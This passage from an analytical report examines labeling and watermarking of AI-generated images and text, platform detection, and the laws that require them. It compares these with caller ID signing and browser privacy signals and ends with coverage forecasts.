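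Labels can also affect how people see the person who disclosed using AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) summarises 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Making disclosure a legal duty may therefore not prevent this loss of trust. Artists face a similar problem. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites evidence that people rate a work lower when they learn, after a first impression, that AI made it.

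### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

The wording of a label matters more for sharing than for belief. LeeYouk and Karahalios report that Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a plain AI label had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. The warnings, alone or combined with the AI label, did more to discourage people from sharing misinformation.

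Wittenberg's experiment used only misleading AI images, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out, so any label that reduced belief looked beneficial. In their own study, which added true claims and human-made images, the same kind of label also had drawbacks.

Software that finds a watermark can automatically label content "AI-generated", but a stronger label such as "misleading" requires someone to check the claim. In an earlier study that Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe, people understood "AI generated" as a statement about the tool but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to deceive. A platform that applied those words automatically would wrongly accuse many people of trying to deceive.

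More detailed disclosures don't reliably prevent a loss of trust. In one experiment, news readers preferred detailed disclosures about AI use and checked sources more often when they saw them, but they also reported less trust and less willingness to subscribe. In another, people reacted better to an AI-generated news image when the publisher said it was used to protect someone's privacy rather than to save money, but they still trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph.

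LeeYouk and Karahalios built a prototype that lets creators mark which parts of an image AI changed and explain why. Viewers can blur those parts and look up a creator's past disclosures. Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried it with posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Creators said it helped them explain their choices, and viewers became more aware of partial edits. But viewers who approved of a disclosure did not always trust the picture. The study was too small to measure how such a design would affect belief, and the design depends on whether creators will do the extra work.

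### Who can run a check

A reader who sees no label can now check images and sound for a mark fairly easily. OpenAI's public tool now accepts audio files and PDFs as well as images. Google offers checks through Gemini, Chrome and Search, and Meta and TikTok introduced public checkers in the summer of 2026. Anthropic has a free checker for the credentials that Claude attaches to files.

Access to text detectors is restricted. Anthropic's watermark detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and EU civil society groups. Businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Content provenance* names only research and academic institutions as examples of who may check text, and the company reviews applications individually. A freelance translator whose client accuses her of using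 Claude would not normally qualify for either detector, although the client might if it is a newspaper or a university.

Aaronson, whose work at OpenAI led to much of this technology, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the European law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). A public detector would help attackers test their edits. The companies also face less legal pressure over text in California, where the duty to offer a detection tool covers only images, video and audio (TechInformed, *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*).

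Restricting access does not ensure that those who have it will interpret the results well. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* raises the same concern as Masnick, that people will use the mark against responsible AI users, and adds that those who know how to remove the mark will escape suspicion more easily if detection becomes the accepted test. Schools are among the organisations that can apply to use Claude's detector, so these problems could soon affect students.

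### Why each detector recognises only one company's output

A text watermark looks like ordinary randomness to anyone without the right key. In the earlier 400-word example, the watermark made 240 words fit the key instead of the 200 expected by chance. If another company tests the same passage with its own key, about 200 words will fit, as in text written by a person. So a teacher who gets a negative result from Claude's detector still doesn't know whether ChatGPT or Gemini wrote the text.

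EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, found that OpenAI's and Google's checkers each cover only their own company's content, even though both companies put SynthID in their images. Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's detector looks for marks from the tools of its parent company, ByteDance.

Content credentials are easier for outsiders to check than watermarks like SynthID-Text, which only those with access to a secret key can read. A credential's signer publishes a key that lets anyone check signatures but not forge them, so readers can use one tool to check credentials from any company.

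Even a credential can produce a confusing result. OpenAI's programming interface returns "not detected" if another company signed the image, even if that company's credential identifies the image as AI-generated. The result still includes the signer's name, but a newsroom whose software checks only the main outcome could miss clear evidence that AI made the picture. The interface also returns separate results for the credential and the watermark, with no overall verdict, so somebody has to decide what to do when only one is present.

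A shared text detector would need the companies either to give their keys to one operator or to answer queries from it. An operator with all the keys would be a valuable target, because anyone who stole them could forge any company's watermark. If the operator forwarded queries instead, the companies could keep their keys, but a teacher who checked one essay would send a student's work to every company in the system.

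The companies would also have to agree on a stricter threshold. If ten independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 1%, about 10% of human-written texts will trigger at least one of them. To keep the combined rate near 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.1%, which would make it miss many more short passages. For images, the proposed second watermark could avoid most of these queries by identifying which detector to use.

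### Indicator's test of company detectors

Public checkers also have to recognise their own companies' output, and most of those tested in August 2026 did not do so reliably. Indicator worked with the human rights group WITNESS to examine 13 companies for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno. Anthropic was not included because Claude doesn't generate photorealistic images or video.

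Seven of the companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests, and only one of the six detectors they found correctly identified all the images from its own company's tool. This is a demanding standard, since missing one image is enough to fail it. The tests also took place within days of new legal duties taking effect, and some of the detectors may have improved since. But an investigator who needed an answer that month could not have relied on most of these detectors.

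Other tests help explain the misses. EBU cites a July Reuters analysis in which Meta's checker failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. EBU itself found that Google's detector could miss an AI image in a photo of a screen showing it.

Nvidia's detector instead looks for statistical traces of generation in video from any company's generator, so it doesn't need a mark. It is aimed at broadcasters and news agencies, and the public can use only a demonstration version. The EBU got mixed results from the detector. A newsroom might use it when the companies' own checkers find nothing, but new generators may not leave the same traces.

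### How platforms treat labeled posts

A platform that recognises AI content can do more than label it. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 40 platforms, of which 18 had rules for labeling AI content. Some platforms also limited how much creators could earn from it or restricted it in other ways.

Outsiders cannot tell from an EU database of moderation decisions how a label alone affects an Instagram post's reach, because the database offers no way to single out labeling decisions. About 9% of the decisions Instagram reported between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and in 99.97% of those it removed the content or reduced its reach. The 99.97% figure mostly describes content that Instagram had already decided to act against, so it doesn't show that Instagram demotes nearly everything it labels.

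Some advertising is subject to stricter rules. Google began requiring election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content in November 2023, and Meta introduced a similar rule for political advertisements in January 2024. Platforms can enforce these rules more easily than rules for ordinary users because political advertisers must verify their identity first.

Users have had less control over what they see. In late 2025 Pinterest and TikTok added settings that let people ask for less AI content, but not remove it entirely. A filter would be a good use for a machine-readable mark, since the user would choose once and software would apply that choice to every post. But it would hide only the content the platform had recognised as AI-generated, so people who turned it on might trust the remaining posts too much.

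Creators have to consider how a label will affect their audience. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found that engagement can fall when content is labeled. An earlier study of ten label designs found no significant change in engagement, but it relied on what participants said they would do. One of the newer studies also varied the amount of AI used, the type of content and the timing of the disclosure, any of which could change the result.

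Some creators already avoid disclosure for this reason. One who makes posts about finance told LeeYouk and Karahalios about using AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout without disclosing it, for fear that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Another described the backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours. These are two people's accounts, but they fit the experiments on trust.

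Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, observes that platforms seem to accept low detection rates for other companies' AI content while making users responsible for disclosing it. This favours creators who don't disclose. Suppose a creator expects 10,000 views on an AI post, or 9,000 with a label. If the platform finds only a third of undisclosed AI posts and merely adds the same label, a creator who doesn't disclose loses 333 views on average, compared with 1,000 for one who does.

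To make honesty the better choice, the platform would have to cut the views of each undisclosed post it finds by more than 3,000. If it found 60% of them, a cut of about 1,700 would be enough. If it also demoted labeled posts, so that an honest label reduced a post's views by 3,000, it would have to cut more than 9,000 of an undisclosed post's 10,000 views at the lower detection rate. YouTube lets creators remove labels that its internal detection system has added, though not those based on more reliable signals. That protects people from the system's mistakes, but it also gives dishonest creators a second chance to avoid the label.

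## What legal duties add

People who use AI often benefit from leaving its output unmarked, and so do some AI companies. Governments can change that by requiring marks and punishing those who omit them. The closest precedent is caller ID, which US phone companies have had to sign digitally since 2021, so we have five years of evidence about what the duty changed.

### How phone companies sign calls

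For decades, anyone with the right equipment could make a call appear to come from any number, which is called spoofing. Some spoofing is legitimate, such as when a business displays its main number instead of an employee's direct line. But fraudsters also use it to impersonate banks and government offices.

Engineers responded with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing caller ID information. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, at first hoped phone companies would adopt it voluntarily. According to the Federal Register (2020), the FCC proposed to require signing if the major companies had not started by the end of 2019. In December 2019, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which made signing compulsory. The general deadline was 30 June 2021, and many small companies had until June 2023.

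Suppose a dentist's office calls a patient. The dentist's phone company signs a short statement containing its own name, the calling number and a letter showing how much the company knows about the caller. The statement travels with the call. The patient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

The letter is the attestation. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes three levels:

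- *A, or full:* the signing company put the call onto the network, knows the customer, and has verified the customer's connection with the number.
- *B, or partial:* the company put the call onto the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the connection with the number.
- *C, or gateway:* the company has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call arrived from abroad, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B.

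The dentist's call gets an A if the company that signs it also assigned the number. If the dentist rents the number from one company and places calls through another, the second company would normally give a B. A correct A shows only that the number is genuine, so a fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way can also get an A, just as a photographer can sign a picture of a staged flood.

### Signatures lost on older networks

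The signature travels only over networks that use internet technology. If a call crosses older equipment at any point, that equipment strips the signature, much as a social network strips the credential from a photograph. Congress told the FCC to give the older networks more time until someone developed a workable alternative. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) shows that this exemption was still in force almost four years after the main deadline, when the agency proposed to end it.

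TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, publishes the share of calls that reach its customers with a signature. The figures below come from its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2022* and its reports for December of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and for August 2026.

| Date | Calls that arrived signed |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | About 24% |
| December 2022 | 26% |
| December 2023 | 33% |
| December 2024 | 47% |
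| December 2025 | 44% |
| August 2026 | 55% |

The FCC cites TransNexus's data, although the company's customers are not a random sample of phone companies and their number has grown. The number of companies signing calls grew throughout 2022, but the share of calls that arrived signed barely changed for most of the year, evidently because many signatures were lost along the way.

A few weak points can cause many calls to lose their signatures. Suppose 95% of calls start with a signature, each call passes between companies three times, and the signature survives each handover 85% of the time. Only 58% of calls would then arrive signed. The largest companies do much better among themselves. TNS (2025), which analyses calls for phone companies, found that 84% of the traffic between seven leading providers was signed in the first half of 2025. It reported that criminals get in through smaller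 companies' older networks.

The FCC (2026) says some of that equipment remains in use partly because of other, outdated rules, written decades ago to encourage companies to build telephone networks. TransNexus suspects that some companies send calls over old equipment to hide that they signed them. It offers no proof, but the exemption makes this possible.

### Robocalls with valid signatures

Robocalls are automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. In December 2022, they made up 7.8% of unsigned calls and 8.4% of all calls in TransNexus's data. Since 26% of calls were signed, this implies that about 10% of signed calls were robocalls. A signed call was slightly more likely to be a robocall than an unsigned one, and about 31% of robocalls were signed.

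The signature had become more informative by August 2026. Robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. The overall rate was 3.2%. If that rate includes unsigned calls, as it did in 2022, at least 43% of robocalls arrived signed.

Many of the signatures on illegal calls contain false attestations. The FCC's 2026 proposal cites a finding by Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, that 48% of illegal calls had an A attestation. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. TNS looked at calls from invalid numbers, for which an A must be wrong. Some of the largest companies had given an A to about 8% of these calls, and smaller ones to 57%.

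Phone companies earn money from the calls they carry, so they have a reason to be lenient about whether a customer has the right to use a number. A company that questions its customers' right to a number may lose them to one that doesn't.

The best-known false attestation involved AI. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Political consultant Steve Kramer had arranged the calls, which displayed the number of an uninvolved local political figure. Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 of them with an A-level attestation, relying on its customer's general assurance that the numbers were legitimate.

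The FCC fined Kramer $6 million and reached a $1 million settlement with Lingo. But the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025) reports that neither the agency nor the Attorney General collected any penalties in 2024 under the main robocall and spoofing law. The FCC cannot force people to pay, so it passed Kramer's unpaid fine to the Justice Department.

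### What the mandate achieved

The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received 47.8 billion robocalls in 2018 and more than 100 billion over 2018 and 2019 (AARP, 2020). The annual total then stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, and was 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) implies a rate of about 51 billion a year.

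These totals are a poor test of call signing because they include appointment reminders and other legitimate calls. Scams accounted for 44% of robocalls in 2019. Complaints to the FCC about deceptive caller ID, which are closer to what the law was meant to change, fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, from 57,075 to 29,180. Complaints about unwanted sales calls fell by only 25%. People don't always know when a number is false, and some may have stopped complaining, but the difference suggests that spoofing became less common.

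YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in December* similarly concluded that signing had materially reduced campaigns based on spoofed numbers, and that the remaining scams had become harder to detect because they looked like ordinary telemarketing. Fraudsters had apparently moved to numbers they could use openly.

The mandate more than doubled the share of calls that arrive signed, and it probably reduced the deception that signing addresses. It also gave investigators the name of the company that vouched for a call. But it did not reduce robocalls overall, because it required phone companies to sign calls before anyone made them check their customers properly.

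In May 2026 the FCC proposed to correct this. Phone companies would have to investigate the companies that send them calls, meet specific conditions before giving an A, and refuse unsigned calls that arrive over internet-based networks. Enforcement could focus on a few companies. The conferencing company ZipDX told the FCC that 25 of the more than 10,000 registered providers carried 80% of the illegal calls it analyzed. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that the agency has since tightened the conditions under which internet phone companies can obtain US numbers.

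### Two privacy signals

Caller ID has no comparison group of similar countries without a mandate. Two browser signals come closer to a controlled comparison, because they use almost the same technology and only one has legal force.

Do Not Track was a short message that a browser sent with each page request, asking the website not to track the visitor. Firefox introduced it in 2011 and the other major browsers followed. Users had to change only one setting, but websites had no duty to respond. A W3C working group spent more than seven years on the standard, but the industry did not agree on a definition of tracking.

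Microsoft turned Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer 10 in 2012. Advertisers replied that a default did not express anyone's choice, and many ignored the signal. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to it, but a site could comply by stating that it did nothing. Yahoo stopped honouring Do Not Track in 2014. Apple removed it from Safari in 2019, partly because the setting could help websites recognise a browser, and Firefox removed it in 2025.

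Global Privacy Control, which a group of browser makers, publishers and privacy advocates launched in 2020, also sends a short message with each request. California's privacy regulations require businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request not to sell or share the user's data. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, including that it had ignored the signal. In 2025 the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million and the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in cases that also involved failures to honour the signal.

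Compliance is still incomplete. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that appeared to ignore the signal. But those businesses risk a penalty, whereas a website that ignored Do Not Track risked almost nothing. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

Besides having legal force, Global Privacy Control sends a narrower request than Do Not Track did, one the law had already defined. An investigator can test a website by turning on the signal and checking whether the site still sends data to advertisers. A law that merely required websites to "respect" Do Not Track would have left them arguing about what that meant.

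### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts separate duties on providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and make the content detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The marking duty does not apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied.

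Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated. They must also disclose AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For an evidently artistic or satirical work, they can make the disclosure in a way that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment of it. Someone who posts a deepfake in a purely personal capacity is not a deployer, so the duty doesn't apply to them.

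The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Under the code, providers mark content with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, while fingerprinting and logging are optional. Providers also have to make their marks detectable by others, although OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, restrict access to their text detectors. For deployers, the code offers an optional EU icon and guidance on where to put it.

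The duties began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

Companies that sign the code can show compliance more easily, because the European Commission says future enforcement will focus on whether they follow it. According to the Commission, 219 of the 266 signatories had signed the deployer section by 18 November, and 56 of those 219 had also signed the provider section. The deployers include Lufthansa, Getty Images, the National Bank of Romania and many small advertising agencies and news sites.

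OpenAI held back an earlier text watermark but has since turned one on for ChatGPT, only in the EU. This is the clearest early evidence of compliance, and the law almost certainly caused it. Detection has gone less well, judging by the tests of public detectors that Indicator and WITNESS ran in August. Regulators have had little time to respond, because the last transition period ended only on 2 December.

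Article 50 does not require social networks to preserve the marks they receive or show them to readers. Many phone call signatures were lost at the same stage, between sender and recipient. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to the public and lists deepfake labels as one possible measure. This gives the Commission some influence over platforms, but this requirement is much less specific than a duty to keep a credential in a file.

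Compliance with the standard is also hard to measure. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether OpenAI's text watermark, which seldom survives moderate editing, is as robust as current technology allows. The code helps by describing acceptable methods, but neither it nor the Act sets the share of marks that must survive ordinary use.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act, known as SB 942, became law in 2024. A second law, AB 853, delayed its start by seven months and extended it to companies that handle content after an AI system generates it.

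| Who must act | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers with more than 1 million monthly users | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| Social networks, search engines and other platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, show it to users, and avoid knowingly stripping it | 1 January 2027 |
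| Websites that offer AI systems for download | Avoid knowingly offering systems that don't add the required disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Let users include provenance data, and turn it on by default, in new devices | 1 January 2028 |

The duty on platforms addresses the problem audits have found most consistently. It applies to data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, which should include content credentials. A company's private watermark may not qualify, so a platform could comply while ignoring many of the most durable marks.

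The duty on download sites could extend marking to the many small apps built on open-weight models. A provider that licenses its system must also require customers to keep the disclosure feature, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a customer has disabled it.

The California law does not cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 30 days would cost $150,000, which a large company could easily afford. The total could be much higher if a court treated every unmarked image as a violation. The state Attorney General's office, which has already enforced Global Privacy Control, can bring cases, as can local government lawyers.

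### China, India and South Korea

China has the most complete set of duties in force. Its labeling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. AI services must visibly label content that could confuse the public. They must also add a hidden label to each file's metadata, with the provider's name and a content number. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

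Platforms must then check the metadata. If they find a hidden label, they must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If they find no label but the uploader declares AI use, they must describe the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but they detect signs of AI generation, they must describe the content as suspected AI. App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and check its labeling materials. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so.

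In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabeled AI content. This shows that the agency is enforcing the rules, but it did not say how much unlabeled content remained, so we can't tell what share of AI content carries a label. The agency also censors political speech, so it may have chosen some targets for reasons other than a missing label.

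India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026. They require prominent labels on realistic synthetic content and, where feasible, permanent metadata that identifies the service used to make it. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answers. A platform that fails to comply risks losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts. The government dropped an earlier proposal that labels cover at least 10% of an image.

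South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires AI companies to disclose generated content, with clearer notice for deepfakes. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The duty applies to businesses that provide AI products and services, so it does not cover ordinary users or the networks where they post.

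### Judging the laws by the precedents

Caller ID and the privacy signals suggest that a legal duty is effective only if it covers the intermediaries that could lose the mark, sets a standard that an outsider can test, and is enforced.

| Law | Duty on platforms | Standard that outsiders can test | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | None in Article 50 | Broad criteria, with methods in a voluntary code | Large maximum fines, but only just begun |
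| California | Yes, from 2027 | Specific contents for hidden disclosures, and a free detector | Modest daily penalties, with an experienced enforcer |
| China | Yes | Compulsory technical standard | Active, but not independent of political control |
| India | Yes | Labels and metadata, with fewer technical details | Platforms risk their legal protection |
| South Korea | No | Disclosure rules | Small fines after a grace period |

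California's law is the best designed of these for images, although its most useful provisions have not yet taken effect. The EU's law carries the strongest financial penalties and is the only one that has clearly affected text watermarking by US companies so far. The two laws could reinforce each other, because an AI company that signs images for Europe will supply the data that California requires platforms to preserve. China already places duties on both AI companies and platforms, but its hidden label relies on metadata, so a screenshot can defeat it unless the platform recognises the content in some other way.

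None of these laws sets a minimum success rate. A regulator could upload 1,000 marked images to a platform, download them again, and count how many kept their marks and how many had a label. This test would reveal much more than a company's statement that it supports C2PA. The FCC had a similar problem when it required phone companies to sign calls, because a company could comply while getting the attestation wrong.

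### Objections to compulsory marks

Critics object that a compulsory label forces people to say something they may not want to. US courts take this objection seriously. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. The law required parodies to carry a label in text as large as any other in the video, and the judge noted that the label would often fill the entire screen. The Supreme Court has allowed governments to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial advertising, but that category doesn't cover satire that isn't selling anything.

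Supporters can reply that a hidden mark does not interrupt the work, and that a duty on the AI company leaves the satirist free to publish. This reply is incomplete, because a platform may turn the hidden mark into a visible label.

 
The EU's lighter rule for satire helps with labels that deployers add, but it doesn't control what a social network displays.

Marks can also threaten users' anonymity. A mark that names only the AI system reveals little about the user, but California requires hidden disclosures to include a unique identifier, which a provider could match with an account if it kept the necessary records. California also bars its detection tools from revealing personal information. In China, a user can ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then keep information about that user for at least six months, which gives dissidents good reason to avoid such a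 service. Laws can reduce this danger by limiting what a mark contains and who can obtain the records behind it.

Honest people can also suffer when a mark goes missing or readers misunderstand it. The FCC acknowledges that phone companies may wrongly block a legitimate call or label it as spam after an older network has removed its signature. Convo, which provides phone services for Deaf people, warned that its users' calls might receive a C and never get through. Similarly, some Claude subscribers feared that clients would misjudge their translated work. Requiring intermediaries to preserve marks would help the callers, but the translators need readers and employers to stop treating a mark as proof of misconduct.

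Small companies may find compliance harder than Google or OpenAI do. California exempts AI providers with up to a million monthly users, and the EU limits small companies' fines. These concessions are sensible, but California's also exempts many of the small image generators that were least likely to mark their images in 2025.

A mandate can also keep old technology in use. The FCC's original rule required phone companies to follow the versions of the signing standards current in March 2020, and in 2026 the agency was still asking whether to require newer ones. The EU plans to review its code at least every two years. That should make it easier to replace a weak watermark, but companies will be less certain about what they need to build.

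Finally, critics point out that criminals will ignore the law, as spammers ignored compulsory subject-line labels. Call signing partly addresses this problem. Even when investigators cannot find the caller, the signature identifies the phone company that let the call onto the network, and the authorities can cut that company off. An unmarked fake video carries no such information. The duties that California places on download sites and China places on app stores come closest to solving this problem for AI content, because regulators can act against a business that distributes unmarked generators without first finding the person who made the fake.

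## Combining the checks into a forecast

Caller ID signing more than doubled when the law required it, yet robocalls stayed about as common. Web labels failed even though a major browser could read them. We can compare the older schemes on the same checks to find out which conditions mattered most, then apply the results to AI content.

### The schemes side by side

In the table, a gatekeeper counts as acting if it made the mark automatic, paid for it or penalised its absence. "Copes with outsiders" means the mark was useful even while many people didn't use it. The ratings are judgments, and some are debatable.

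| Scheme | Early private benefit | Gatekeeper acted | Survives transit | Resists removal and forgery | Copes with outsiders | Who reads it | Legal duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software | No | 95–99% of Chrome page loads |
| Route signing (RPKI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software | No | Over half of IPv4 routes |
| DNSSEC, .nl domains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software | No | Over half of domains |
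| Email authentication | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Software | No | DMARC records on 52% of top domains |
| Printer tracking dots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Investigators | No | Many colour laser printers |
| Content ID | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Software | Partly | 2.2 billion claims in 2024 |
| Caller ID signing | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Software | Yes | 55% of calls arrive signed |
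| Global Privacy Control | No | No | Yes | – | Yes | Software | Yes | Companies fined, compliance incomplete |
| Do Not Track | No | No | Yes | – | Yes | Software | No | Abandoned |
| DNSSEC, .com domains | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software | No | About 5% of domains |
| Company names in browsers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | People | No | Browsers removed them |
| P3P privacy codes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Software | No | Errors on 34% of sites, then obsolete |
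| PICS web labels | No | No | Yes | No | No | Software | No | Discontinued |
| Signed personal email | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | People | No | 2.8% of one university's messages |
| SDMI music watermarks | No | No | – | No | No | Software | No | Never adopted |
| Photo metadata | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Both | No | 10 of 15 sites removed some |
| Robots.txt | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Software | No | 26% average compliance with a full ban |
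| "ADV" email labels | No | No | Yes | No | No | Both | Yes | On 2% of messages reviewed |

Six schemes had a gatekeeper that acted, and all six became common. Of the other twelve, only caller ID signing and Global Privacy Control came into substantial use, and both were backed by law. The "ADV" label was also backed by law but did not come into substantial use.

The two DNSSEC rows are the nearest thing to an experiment, since the Dutch registry's discounts are the main known difference between them.

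Technical quality is a weaker predictor of whether a scheme succeeds. Personal email signatures were cryptographically sound, but hardly anyone used them. Eight of the ten schemes that failed survived transit intact. Surviving transit matters more after adoption, when it limits what a scheme can achieve, as it did for caller ID. No scheme that relied on ordinary people to notice the mark became common.

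Marks on AI images most resemble caller ID signing. The law requires them, but they bring little private benefit and intermediaries lose many of them, although a few large companies could still act as gatekeepers. Marks on AI text are in a worse position, because few people can read them and the law that requires them is European.

### AI images

An AI image reaches a reader with a label only if the tool that made it marked it, the mark was still readable when someone uploaded the image, and the platform showed a label. If tools mark 80% of AI images, 70% of those images still have a readable mark at upload, and platforms label 60% of those, then about 34% of AI images (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) reach readers with a label.

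| Input | Value | Basis | Plausible range | Images labeled across that range | Images labeled if the input were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes from a tool that marks | 80% | Assumed | 60–95% | 25–40% | 42% |
| Mark survives until upload | 70% | Assumed | 40–90% | 19–43% | 48% |
| Platform shows a label | 60% | Measured | 41–82% | 23–46% | 56% |

Platforms have the most room to improve the result. If they labeled every marked image they received, the share would rise from 34% to 56%, whereas it would rise only to 42% if every AI tool added marks. Across the plausible ranges, the survival of marks matters about as much as platform labeling, but we know much less about survival.

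The 80% is an assumption because nobody has counted AI images by source. In 2025, Rijsbosch and colleagues found marks on images from eight of ten systems whose makers used their own model, but some of those systems produce far more images than others. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, lists Google's image watermark as surviving over 99% of common edits. This helps only if a platform checks for the watermark, and TikTok names only signed metadata and its own AI effects as detection methods.

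The 60% comes from the September upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which platforms labeled 36 of 59 uploads. Without the Luma files, which had only a visible logo, the rate was 34 of 52, or 65%. But some labels were hidden in post descriptions. If labels were visible as often in the test as in the researchers' larger sample, about half of the uploads had a label that viewers could see without clicking. Using 50% instead of 60% lowers the final result to 28%.

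The same researchers found that on real accounts, 33% of deepfakes about subjects such as war and elections had a platform's label, close to the calculated 34%. The agreement is partly luck, because creators had added about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok themselves. If that was also true of these deepfakes, platforms had automatically labeled only about 20% of them. If platforms label 60% of the deepfakes that arrive with a readable mark, then only about a third arrived with one, rather than the 56% assumed above (0.8 × 0.7).

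The sample included posts from as early as August 2023, when fewer tools added marks, and political deepfakes are not typical AI images. Even so, 34% may be somewhat optimistic for automatic labels.

Multiplying averages also requires the three inputs to be unrelated. Suppose half of the marked images come from large companies, with a 90% survival rate and an 80% labeling rate, and the other half come from small ones, with rates of 50% and 40%. The averages are still 70% and 60%, but 37% of all AI images now reach readers labeled, because the marks that survive best are also the ones platforms recognise.

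Finally, a share of images can differ from a share of views. The deepfakes for which Rijsbosch and colleagues had viewing figures had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few posts received most of the views.

### AI text

Text has no equivalent of a social network that checks uploads for watermarks and displays the result. The calculation for text therefore needs another step, in which someone with the right detector checks it and tells the reader.

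| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from a model that watermarks it | 40% | Assumed |
| Is long and varied enough to detect | 70% | Estimated from OpenAI's tests |
| Keeps its watermark after editing | 50% | Assumed |
| Someone checks it and tells the reader | 5% | Assumed |

The first three inputs give 14% coverage. When the last input is included, only 0.7% of AI text reaches readers with a warning based on its watermark.

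The 40% allows for Claude and Gemini, which add watermarks widely, and for ChatGPT, which does so only in the EU. If OpenAI extended its watermark to the rest of the world and the first input doubled, coverage would rise to 28%, but still only 1.4% would reach readers with a warning. A watermark that survived all editing would have the same effect. Only wider checking could make a large difference, since checking every text would raise the share that reaches readers with a warning to 14%.

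Very short texts may stay outside the system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an interview with Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code. She said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed a 200-token threshold with major providers. That is about 150 words, longer than most comments and many product reviews.

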